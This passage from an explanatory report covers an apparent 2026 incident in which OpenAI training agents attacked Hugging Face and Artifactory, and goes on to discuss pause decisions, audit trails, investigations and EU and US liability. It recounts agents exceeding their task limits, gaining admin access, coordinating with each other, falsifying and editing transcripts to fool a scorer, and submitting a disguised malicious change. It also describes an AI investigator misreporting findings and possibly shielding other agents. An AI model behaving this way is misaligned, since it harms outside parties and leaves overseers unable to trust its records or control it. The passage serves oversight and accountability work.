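Stopping can be very expensive. After the incident OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks, and its largest planned run remained on hold after that, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. But most of that cost came from stopping late. Pausing one evaluation for an hour costs far less, and a simple calculation shows how cautious a company can afford to be. A pause is worth making when

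chance that the alert is real > C / (C + L)

C is the loss from a needless pause, and L is the loss that a justified pause prevents. Suppose a needless pause loses one hour of work and an incident loses two weeks, or 336 hours. The threshold, C/(C + L), is then 1/337, so the company should pause even if there is only a 0.3% chance that the alert is real. This threshold is too high, because the calculation leaves out the harm to Hugging Face and treats an hour of one evaluation as equal to an hour of all the training that OpenAI paused.

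The calculation treats each alert separately, but how staff respond to one depends on how many others they get. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of agents in these experiments in the tens of thousands. If there were 30,000 and the monitor wrongly paged staff about one in a thousand of them, staff would get 30 false pages. At half an hour each, investigating them would take 15 hours, much of it at night. Staff would soon learn to close pages quickly, as users learn to approve permission prompts. Only severe alerts should therefore page anyone, and the company should track how many of those are false.

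Pausing fewer agents, perhaps only the one that caused the alert, would also save money. That would have failed in July, because the agents passed their discoveries to others in separate runs. When agents share a service, the pause has to cover all of them until someone has shown that they aren't communicating.

Pausing a test rarely hurts anyone outside the company, but stopping a deployed agent can. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's records may leave them duplicated or missing. A deployer should decide beforehand where its agents can safely stop, and give the people on call a way to stop them there.

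### Who approves the restart

Better alerts would not have corrected the decision of 7 July. Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that each group saw the agents' activity as a different kind of problem. A researcher reading a transcript would see odd model behaviour, a security tool would register suspicious network traffic, and whoever ran Artifactory would see an outage. Each view suggested a different fix. More monitoring or more reviewers would have added records, but would not have produced a judgement about the evaluation as a whole.

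Singh is particularly worried that people will treat a repair as reason enough to restart. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar pattern, which she called the normalization of deviance, in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Engineers and managers repeatedly judged technical problems to be manageable, and each decision to proceed made the next one easier. At OpenAI, fixing Artifactory dealt with how the agents had got in, but not with why they kept trying or what they would do when they found another flaw.

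Singh proposes that a safety team assess the findings of research and security staff before work resumes. The team should be able to demand changes to more than the broken service and to refuse a restart, and the company should record the evidence and reasons for each decision.

The argument builds on *The Oversight Fallacy*, for which Passi and Singh studied scientists testing AI agents in a computational biology laboratory. They conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the system, can observe what it does and can control it. By this account, the responders of 27 June could observe the agents but probably underestimated them, while the leaders of 5 July had control but had not seen the message board.

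A safety team's veto could become a formality, especially if the executives who set the release date also set the team's budget. The team could also have made the wrong decision in July, since the agents used flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about. But it would have had a reason to consider the late-May sighting, the June alert and the July compromise together, which apparently nobody did.

The proposal works better for restarting a run than for stopping one. When agents are attacking someone, a meeting between three teams takes too long, so any trained responder should be able to pause a run alone. A restart can usually wait a day, so it can require agreement from people who have seen all the evidence. OpenAI has promised to define the rights to pause and restart runs, but it did not specify in its August documents who will hold them.

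### Whether people will raise the alarm

Escalation also depends on employees believing that they may speak up. Four months before the first sighting, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) already told managers to escalate issues promptly and promised to protect employees who raised concerns in good faith. Even with this policy in place, news of the message board evidently did not reach the leaders who needed it in July.

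At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two had helped investigate the incident, and one of those two was the technical contact for METR, the research organisation that examined the agents' behaviour. Forlini (2026) reports both sides in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI says the three repeatedly broke its rules on handling information, and it has not linked the dismissals to METR or to the incident. The former employees deny leaking, and wrote in an open letter that such abrupt dismissals make colleagues afraid to speak.

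OpenAI has not published its specific reasons, so outsiders can't judge who is right. The effect on an on-call engineer may be much the same whoever is right. An engineer deciding at night whether to halt an expensive run over an alert that might be false will think about what happened to other people who caused trouble. A company can make that decision easier by writing down in advance that a pause within the rules is correct even if the alert proves false, and by having a senior person say so the first time this happens.

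## Keeping records and investigating failures

An engineer who pauses a run at night, or lets one continue, may have to explain that choice weeks later. OpenAI's published account of 27 June includes the on-call staff's advice but not their reasons, so nobody outside the company can judge that advice. An audit trail is a record from which an outsider can reconstruct what the agent did, what the monitor checked and who decided, which should make such a judgement possible.

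Ordinary computer logs are not enough to explain a failure. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that they show a process starting or a file changing, but the security team must still work out why an agent did it. In the case of the deleted branches, the server's log would list the deletions under the agent's account but contain nothing about the programmer's instruction, the reviewer or the team leader.

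### What one entry should contain

Here is a complete entry for that case, with invented details. The software that runs the reviewer writes the entry after the decision but before the command runs, so that if a crash erases the result, the decision is still on record.

| Field | Sample entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 4182, 10 November 2026, 14:02:10 UTC | When was this, and is any entry missing? |
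| Agent and account | Coding agent, version 7.1, session 88, account "agent-dev" | Which system acted, and with what permissions? |
| Instruction | "Clean up old branches", typed by employee 203 at 14:01:52 | What did the user ask for? |
| Action requested | Delete six named branches from the shared server (full command attached) | What was the agent about to do? |
| What the monitor received | The instruction and the command, but not who last edited each branch (exact copy attached) | Could the monitor have known about the danger? |
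| Monitor version | Reviewer model 4.2, in use since 3 November | Is this the monitor that the company tested? |
| Policy | Vendor's default rules of 1 November, accepted by employee 114, the team leader | Who decided what the monitor could approve? |
| Verdict and reason | Allowed: "The user asked for a clean-up" | What was the justification at the time? |
| Human decision | None, because the policy did not require one | Did a person approve this? |
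| Time available to a person | None, because the software releases approved commands at once | Could a person have stopped it? |
| Result | See entry 4183, copied from the server's own log | What happened next? |
| Fingerprints | Those of entry 4181 and of this entry | Has anyone changed the record since? |

The copy of what the monitor received is probably the easiest field to leave out, because it takes up the most space. Without it, an investigator can't tell whether the reviewer misjudged the danger or, as here, never had the relevant fact.

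The version field can be just as useful. If the team leader's test report dates from October, the company never tested the version of the reviewer that approved this command. The written reason needs more caution, since a model's account of its reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. It belongs in the record as the monitor's statement, just as an inquiry keeps a witness's statement without assuming it is correct.

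Writing "None" under "Human decision" is better than leaving it blank, because a blank could mean that the software asked nobody, that somebody didn't reply, or that the recording failed. If a person did approve the command, the entry should include what the screen displayed, when it appeared, when the person answered and how many other requests were waiting. An approval given after two seconds, with 50 more requests waiting, is stronger evidence of a problem with the arrangement than with the person. Recording these details helps to protect reviewers from being blamed for a workload that somebody else set.

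Exact times also show where a delay occurred. OpenAI reported another incident, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites the report as an example of evidence making misbehaviour easier to notice. The monitor flagged the agent within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, and staff ended the run 2.5 hours after that. Since detection was quick, an investigator would ask why 2.5 hours passed between the start of the review and the end of the run.

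A company can test its audit trail by giving one entry to someone outside the team and asking who allowed the action, based on what information and under whose rules. If that person has to ask the programmer, the entry is incomplete.

### What Codex records

Codex can already record much of this. It exports users' prompts, approval decisions, command results, external tool use, and the network connections it allowed or denied. It uses OpenTelemetry, an open format for sending this data to other software. Enterprise and education customers can also get activity logs through OpenAI's compliance platform.

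OpenAI's list of events doesn't include the exact material the reviewer received, the reviewer's version or the policy in force. A customer should check for these in its own exported logs and save them separately if they are missing. A separate setting controls whether prompts are logged, and OpenAI turns it on in its sample configuration. A company that leaves it off may later have a record of the command that was run but not of the instruction behind it.

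The sample configuration also sends the log to an address on the programmer's computer, presumably so that another program can forward it. A separate sample lets the agent communicate with programs on the same computer. A company that copies both samples should check whether the agent could send false entries to its own log.

At OpenAI, an AI triage agent reads these logs when a security tool reports that Codex has done something unusual. It examines the request, the approvals and the results, then passes its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or something to escalate. This is sensible, but the triage agent is also an AI monitor, so its conclusions should go into the record too. Otherwise nobody will be able to find the cases it wrongly described as harmless.

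### Keeping the agent away from its own record

Rein argues that companies should treat an agent's transcripts, reasoning and other output as untrusted, and should give the systems that record and display them the same protection as other security-critical infrastructure. A log is useful against a hostile agent only if the agent can't interfere with it, though current agents are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from people.

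According to the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, at least 20% of the agents studied from the Hugging Face incident showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. They believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. Some agents edited or deleted logs of their actions that they found on the machines where they were working. This did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because OpenAI recorded those through a separate mechanism.

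In the cases the investigators saw, agents tampered with transcripts to fool the scorer, not people. An agent may therefore damage evidence that people need without planning to escape their oversight. It only has to care about its score and believe that the record affects that score.

For the shared server, the agent's account should not have permission to write to the audit log. The software that passes requests to the reviewer should write the entries, using its own account on another machine. The programmer and the team leader shouldn't be able to edit the entries either, since both may have to answer for the contents. The log can include the agent's explanation if the software labels it as the agent's statement.

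Investigators also need to know who could have altered the evidence before they collected it. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator permissions over the system that hosted their message board. OpenAI copied the board's messages on 20 July. METR considers it unlikely that the agents altered the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out.

### How chained hashes reveal later changes

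A hash function turns text of any length into a short fingerprint, and a good one gives a completely different fingerprint if a single letter changes. In a chained log, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing one entry changes its fingerprint and all the later ones.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but a toy version is enough to show how a chain works. Give each letter its position in the alphabet and add up the letters in the entry. Then add seven times the previous fingerprint and keep the last two digits. Suppose that a log has three one-word entries, and somebody later changes "allowed" to "refused" to make it look as if the agent had ignored the reviewer:

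| Entry | Original | Fingerprint | After the change | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | 7 × 0 + 105 = 105, so 05 | request | 05 |
| 2 | allowed | 7 × 5 + 72 = 107, so 07 | refused | 7 × 5 + 78 = 113, so 13 |
| 3 | deleted | 7 × 7 + 55 = 104, so 04 | deleted | 7 × 13 + 55 = 146, so 46 |

The third entry's text is the same in both versions, but its fingerprint has changed from 04 to 46. An auditor who wrote down 04 at the time will know that someone has altered the log.

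This works only if the auditor kept the 04 somewhere else. Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint after the change, and the new chain will look consistent. A company should therefore send the latest fingerprint, perhaps every hour, to a place that neither the agent nor the log's administrators can alter. The chain still doesn't protect an entry that someone writes and changes before the company sends the next fingerprint. The toy function is also weak because it has only 100 possible fingerprints, so a forger could easily find a different word that gives the same one. Nobody has published a practical way to do this for SHA-256.

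Hashing also doesn't detect entries that were false when they were written. If the software wrote "refused" when the reviewer had allowed the command, the chain would preserve the mistake. The best protection is a second source that the agent doesn't control, which is why the sample entry takes its result from the server's log. If the reviewer's entry read "refused" but the server's log showed that the branches had been deleted, somebody would notice the contradiction.

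A chain also doesn't contain anything that the software failed to record. Most of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because resetting the agents' machines had wiped the most recent part. A recorder can limit this problem by sending a short signal every minute, so a gap in the signals shows when it stopped working.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

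The AI Act makes logging compulsory for high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses of AI in hiring, credit and education. It would normally include a hiring system like the one that rejected April, but not an ordinary coding agent. Three of its articles deal with logs ("provider" is roughly the Act's word for the developer):

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, to follow its performance after it goes on the market, and to monitor it in use.
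- Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, again for the logs under their control.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so a company should check the current date for its kind of system.

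For most systems, Article 12 lists the purposes that logs must serve and lets the provider choose what to record. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. A company could sensibly record who verified each alert from any AI monitor whose alerts go to a person, even where the law doesn't require it.

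The words "under their control" leave a gap, because the developer may hold the reviewer's inputs while the deployer holds the server's log. Each can meet its own duty without having a complete record, and a colleague who asks about a lost branch could get only part of the answer from each. Their contract should specify who keeps which records and how quickly the other side can get them.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been developing a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which may eventually specify some of the detail. Formats such as OpenTelemetry let a company search the records of several products together. But a common format doesn't ensure that anyone has recorded what the monitor received.

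### How long to keep records and who may read them

Keeping logs for six months is enough to investigate many failures but not all. OpenAI's investigators found that its agents had first written a file to Artifactory on 20 April, three months before the alert that led the company to discover the attack. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, it might have concluded that the trouble began in June. Even six months would be too short if a colleague returned from a long leave and discovered that a branch had been missing for most of a year.

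Repairs can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI took the compromised Artifactory service offline on 5 July, its responders preserved the old storage before switching to a new version, which presumably made it easier to reconstruct the events of the spring. A company's incident instructions should include this step, because people trying to restore a service will not always think of it.

But keeping everything indefinitely is dangerous too. An agent's log can contain private messages, passwords and careless remarks by the programmer, and anyone who steals the log gets all of it. European data protection law also forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires.

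The company can keep the sensitive text in a separate store, with restricted access and an earlier deletion date, and put only the text's fingerprint in the chained log. It can then delete the text on schedule without breaking the chain. The software should add a random value to the text before it calculates the fingerprint, and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise somebody could guess a short text, such as a person's name, and check the guess against the fingerprint.

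Scheduled deletion should stop as soon as anyone reports an incident. The system should log every time someone opens the sensitive store, so that a manager who reads programmers' prompts out of curiosity has to explain it.

### Investigating with more evidence than people can read

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face incident. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, where agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files.

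Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If they averaged only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 31 years of full-time work to finish them.

OpenAI supplied the evidence in stages, starting with about 80 selected transcripts and then adding around 200. After the second visit, the investigators estimated that these contained a minority of the agents' activity related to the attack, and OpenAI put the share at roughly 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators learned only then that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. They might never have found this if they had accepted the first selection, though they report no sign that OpenAI deliberately withheld anything.

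METR also checked how complete the final set of transcripts was. It picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search for the origin of each. The search found the exact point at which an agent wrote the message in 93 cases, and a likely writer for six more. METR concludes that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. An assessor could use the same method on any company's records by starting from known events and counting how many appear in the log.

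The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct those times in the time available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to check the clock or receive a dated reply from a website. In a test of this method, the median error was about 12 seconds, though one estimate was off by about nine hours. Recording the time of each action would have been much easier than estimating it afterwards.

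### How far to trust an AI investigator

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, often by managing large groups of other agents, while a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted messages by topic. The investigators used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided for free. OpenAI also had to remove the filters that block hacking-related requests, which had interfered with the analysis. An outsider with an ordinary account would have had trouble doing the same work.

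GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack. About 5% of the agents involved ran on it, and the rest ran on a more persistent internal model.

METR acknowledges that the investigators could verify little of their AI agents' work. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked samples but had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent". One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice some of these mistakes for a while, and they expect others remain.

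They also worried about bias, because Sol often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and made it sound routine in the description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Such summaries could make the agents seem better intentioned or better coordinated than they were.

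Sol could also have lied. The investigators noticed no specific case, but they aren't confident they would have caught one. They point out that the same model had worked with other agents on things it knew were forbidden, and that reading about this might have made it more inclined to protect those agents.

The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Nobody had that much time, so the realistic alternative was to examine far less of the evidence. I think the investigators were right to use AI agents, especially as they described the weaknesses openly. But readers should trust findings that rest on a quoted message or a simple count more than Sol's judgements about what the agents wanted.

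An investigator who delegates in this way is in much the same position as a team leader who relies on an approval reviewer, and can use similar checks:

- Include a model from another developer. It may share some of the first model's errors, but it has less reason to sympathise with that model's own actions.
- Plant a few invented events in a copy of the records and count how many the AI investigator finds. The investigators' first search for deception missed the falsified outputs altogether, and a later search missed some cases that they already knew about.
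- Require an exact reference to the record for every claim, so that a person can look it up quickly.
- Have people read a random sample that the model did not choose.

Somebody must still be accountable for the report's conclusions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt put their names on it and state that they stand by its main claims, which GPT-5.6 Sol could not meaningfully do.

### When the transcript itself is wrong

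At least 96 of the transcripts, or just over 7%, showed a different command from the one the agent's machine had run, or a result that the command had not produced. In one example, an agent appears to run a command that should print the word "REAL", but the transcript contains "SPOOFTEST". Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test like this one. They think the true share is somewhat higher and that they could have missed subtler cases.

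OpenAI's technical report seems to contradict this. It states that none of the manipulation attempts the company observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Neither report explains the difference, and METR published its report without having seen OpenAI's.

The most likely explanation is that they are describing different kinds of interference. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt distinguishes false outputs from later edits. Agents changed some logs on their own machines, but the investigators never saw them edit the source OpenAI used to produce the transcripts. If OpenAI means that agents did not alter its stored logs, the two statements are compatible. In that case, the logs accurately preserved what reached them, and checking a chain of hashes would not have exposed the false content in those 96 transcripts because it was already false when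 it was logged.

If OpenAI means that its graders and monitors would have seen what the agents really did, METR's finding counts against that claim, unless those systems read a more accurate log. METR guesses that a model grading these runs would have read transcripts like the ones the investigators had. These evaluations had no model grading the transcripts and no chain-of-thought monitor, so the false outputs had nothing to mislead at the time. OpenAI's statement may also be true for that reason, which is less reassuring.

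OpenAI's statement shouldn't reassure companies much until OpenAI explains it. A monitor can read an unaltered transcript and still approve something harmful because the transcript contains a false result. In July, the same transcripts also showed the agents' preparations, and the agents discussed the deception openly in their written reasoning, so a careful reader could have caught it. A more secretive agent might leave neither clue. The monitor would then need evidence from outside the agent's machine, such as records from the server or network the agent was using.

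### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, almost all about the agents, including what they did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the security compromise went, and how OpenAI investigated the incident and planned to prevent another. The investigators therefore did not assess the advice of 27 June or the decision to restart on 7 July. The public has mainly OpenAI's own account of both.

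OpenAI could also remove any information that wasn't already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. The report states at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Including such a statement is good practice because it tells readers whether the investigators think a gap matters.

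The investigators took no payment besides the credits. However, METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

Other reviews have given the company even more power. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. Even an unused veto weakens the evidence, because the public would not normally hear about a review that a company had blocked. METR expects different terms in future. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced much wider access for six METR staff and gave up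 the power to veto their reports, but kept the right to make narrow redactions.

### What a fuller investigation would need

METR had set out what it wanted from such investigations before its August report appeared. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from several major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The August investigation met only some of its requirements:

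| What METR wants | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | Nearly complete transcripts for one week, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None |

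The internal model was unavailable because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible safety measure, but it prevented anyone outside the company from testing whether the model would do the same again, or something worse. A company could keep a copy on isolated machines for investigators to use under supervision.

OpenAI did examine the training itself, and found that agents' attempts to probe systems outside their task had become more common over one training run and that the training process had sometimes rewarded these attempts. METR would like outsiders to be able to check findings like this, and also to remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing the basic facts from a narrower one.

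In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026), the president of METR, said that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed from AI systems. METR mostly requests this kind of information, about models and how they came to behave as they did. To establish accountability, investigators would also need records of what people knew and decided. The NTSB's inquiry into the Tempe crash covered Uber's management as well as the car and its operator. In an equivalent inquiry at OpenAI, investigators would ask who received the on-call staff's advice on 27 June, what that person knew about the message board, and who approved the restart ten days later.

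## Establishing who is legally liable

An investigation can explain a failure without compensating anyone for it. To get compensation, a person who has suffered a loss needs someone to sue, a legal rule that requires that defendant to pay, and enough evidence to satisfy a court.

Suppose an engineer at a company that hosts online family photo albums asks a coding agent to remove old test accounts. The agent's search also finds a real customer who named her account "Test Kitchen" twelve years ago. The agent requests permission to delete the matching accounts and their backups, an AI reviewer approves the request, and the customer loses all her photographs. The agent and the reviewer come from different suppliers, so the possible defendants are the company, the engineer and the two suppliers.

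| Possible defendant | What the customer might argue | The likely reply | The most useful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer (user) | The instruction was careless | "I used the tools I was given" | The exact instruction |
| The photo company (deployer) | It let an agent delete backups without asking a person | "We used a reputable reviewer" | The agent's permissions and the company's own tests |
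| The agent's developer | The agent ignored signs that the account was real | "The photo company gave it permission to delete" | What the agent had read |
| The monitor's supplier | The reviewer approved what it was meant to stop | "We advised human review of risky actions" | What the reviewer received |

The customer would probably sue the photo company first. She has a contract with it, and in most legal systems an employer must pay for its employees' careless mistakes at work, so she would gain little by suing the engineer. The company would then try to recover the money from its suppliers, whose contracts probably cap what they owe. The customer has no contract with either supplier, so she could sue them only under negligence or product liability law.

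### Human oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives oversight duties to both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of that provision, requires the provider to design the system so that natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies) can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

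- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

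The provider only has to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much. Nobody has to show that overseers resist this tendency, and awareness alone does little to prevent it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that it is still difficult to define when oversight is "effective" or when overseers recognise the bias. A deployer that has tested its human reviewers with planted errors will have much better evidence than one that has only kept their training certificates.

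An AI monitor can help people carry out these duties but cannot replace them. Article 14 lets providers build oversight measures into a system, and a monitor that flags anomalies or triggers a stop could be one of them. But a deployer that assigns oversight only to a monitor has not complied, however low the monitor's miss rate. For systems that identify people biometrically, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, and a monitor cannot count as either of them. This requirement has exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

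How much the people behind a monitor must do is less clear. Suppose an agent rejects job applicants like April, a monitor checks every rejection, and a recruiter sees only those the monitor flags. The employer could point out that Article 14 adjusts oversight to the system's risks and autonomy and does not require a person to approve every decision. Baum and colleagues also say that setting an agent's limits in advance is arguably in line with the article. But the recruiter must be able to override the system "in any particular situation", and she can't override a rejection she never sees. The arrangement would be easier to defend if she could open any decision, regularly read a sample of unflagged rejections and suspend the agent.

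Courts have not had a chance to settle this because the duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, including the logging duties, partly because technical standards were late. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in certain products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

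The photo company would probably owe none of these duties even then, because clearing out accounts is not a high-risk use. A monitor can itself be high-risk if it is a safety component of something like an electricity supply. Under the amending regulation, a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software meant solely for automation or convenience does not qualify. The way a supplier describes its monitor may therefore affect which duties apply.

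### Why a reviewer does not take over a controller's accountability

The customer has a right to compensation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but not under the AI Act. The photo company is what the GDPR calls the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. It must protect the data against accidental loss and be able to show that it complied. Deleting the photographs by mistake is a personal data breach, which the company must report to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

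Adding a reviewer does not shift this accountability away from the controller. A human reviewer is usually an employee acting for the controller, and an AI monitor is not a legal person. The monitor's supplier may be a processor, an organisation that handles personal data on the controller's behalf. A processor must pay for damage if it broke its own duties under the GDPR or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. Even then, if the controller is partly responsible, the customer can claim the full amount from the controller, which can then recover the supplier's share from the supplier.

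The controller avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice considered this defence in a case against juris, a German legal database company that kept sending marketing to a lawyer who had objected. The company blamed an employee for not following its instructions, and the court held that this was not enough. The photo company's defence would also fail if it blamed a careless human reviewer, and blaming software that it chose should work no better. The customer still has to show that she suffered damage, which can include distress, because a breach alone is not enough.

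EDPS warns companies not to add a person to deflect accountability for a system's decisions, though it offers no legal interpretation. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it suggests presuming that the system operates autonomously. Its example is the police in Durham, England, who began using software in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the software. The GDPR also restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means, such as April's rejection. An employer can't be sure of avoiding those restrictions by having someone approve whatever the software recommends.

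### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets the customer claim from the two suppliers without proving carelessness. It covers software, including software that runs on a supplier's own servers, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, whose application to software was disputed, but a substantial update after 9 December 2026 can bring them under the new rules.

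Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and they can claim for lost data only if they did not use it professionally. The directive would not help if "Test Kitchen" had been a caterer's business account. It covers the cost of restoring data, but family photographs that nobody can restore may have little market value. National law determines whether the customer can recover anything for distress.

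A claimant has to prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the purpose of a product is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, a court must also take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. This could expose suppliers of monitors to more liability than suppliers of agents, because the main reason to have a monitor is to stop harmful actions. A single miss does not automatically make a monitor defective, since nobody can reasonably expect it to catch everything. The supplier's warnings may affect what people can expect, but the supplier cannot exclude its liability to the customer by contract.

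She is unlikely to have much evidence of her own. The directive deals with this in several steps:

1. The customer presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as an email in which the photo company admits that an agent deleted her account.
2. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate and must take account of trade secrets.
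3. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
4. Even after full disclosure, proof may be excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex. If the customer shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court then presumes it.

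The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, but it needs good records to do so, so a supplier with poor logs is in a weak position. If the supplier has records but produces only an unusable part of them, the court may treat this as a failure to disclose. If it never kept any, it may have nothing to disclose, but the customer will find it harder to prove her case, which makes the court more likely to apply the presumption in the fourth step.

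Suppose the photo company had written an exception telling the reviewer to allow the deletion of any account with "test" in its name. A supplier with a copy of that policy could show that its reviewer had worked as configured. Without the copy, it might be held liable for the photo company's decision. The photo company needs good records too, because the GDPR requires it to show that its security was appropriate, and because it will struggle to recover money from a supplier if it can't show what the supplier's model did.

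*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses case studies from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. An irresponsible developer may not benefit, because its logs can prove that staff knew about a danger and did nothing. The directive gives companies less reason to try to avoid such proof by keeping thin records. American federal courts are more forgiving of missing records. If a company loses electronic records that it should have preserved for a lawsuit, the judge can tell the jury to presume the records were unfavorable to the company only if it intended to deprive the other side of them.

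### Negligence and agency law in the United States

An American customer would probably sue for negligence. She would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her loss. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites the state's version of the rule, which makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person.

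Judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test of reasonable care in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it left out a precaution for which

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose having a person approve every deletion of backups would cost the photo company $5,000 a year and would remove a 2% annual chance of losing data worth $1 million. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, which is more than the check would cost, so omitting it was negligent. Courts rarely calculate this precisely, but P depends partly on the monitor's miss rate. A company can defend its choice if it has measured that rate, but otherwise it must explain why it didn't.

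The customer may still recover nothing, even if the defendant was careless. Many American courts do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, and courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

Under agency law, if a human assistant had carelessly deleted the account at work, the photo company would have to pay even if it had chosen, trained and supervised the assistant well. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, says that a computer program cannot be an agent and treats it as a tool of the person who uses it. The deletion is then the company's own act, but not necessarily a careless one, so the customer has to show that a person made a careless decision, perhaps by letting the AI agent delete backups. A company could therefore make its customers' claims harder to prove by replacing an employee with an AI agent.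 Courts or legislatures could remove this advantage by making companies pay for an AI agent's mistakes as they do for an employee's.

### California's AB 316

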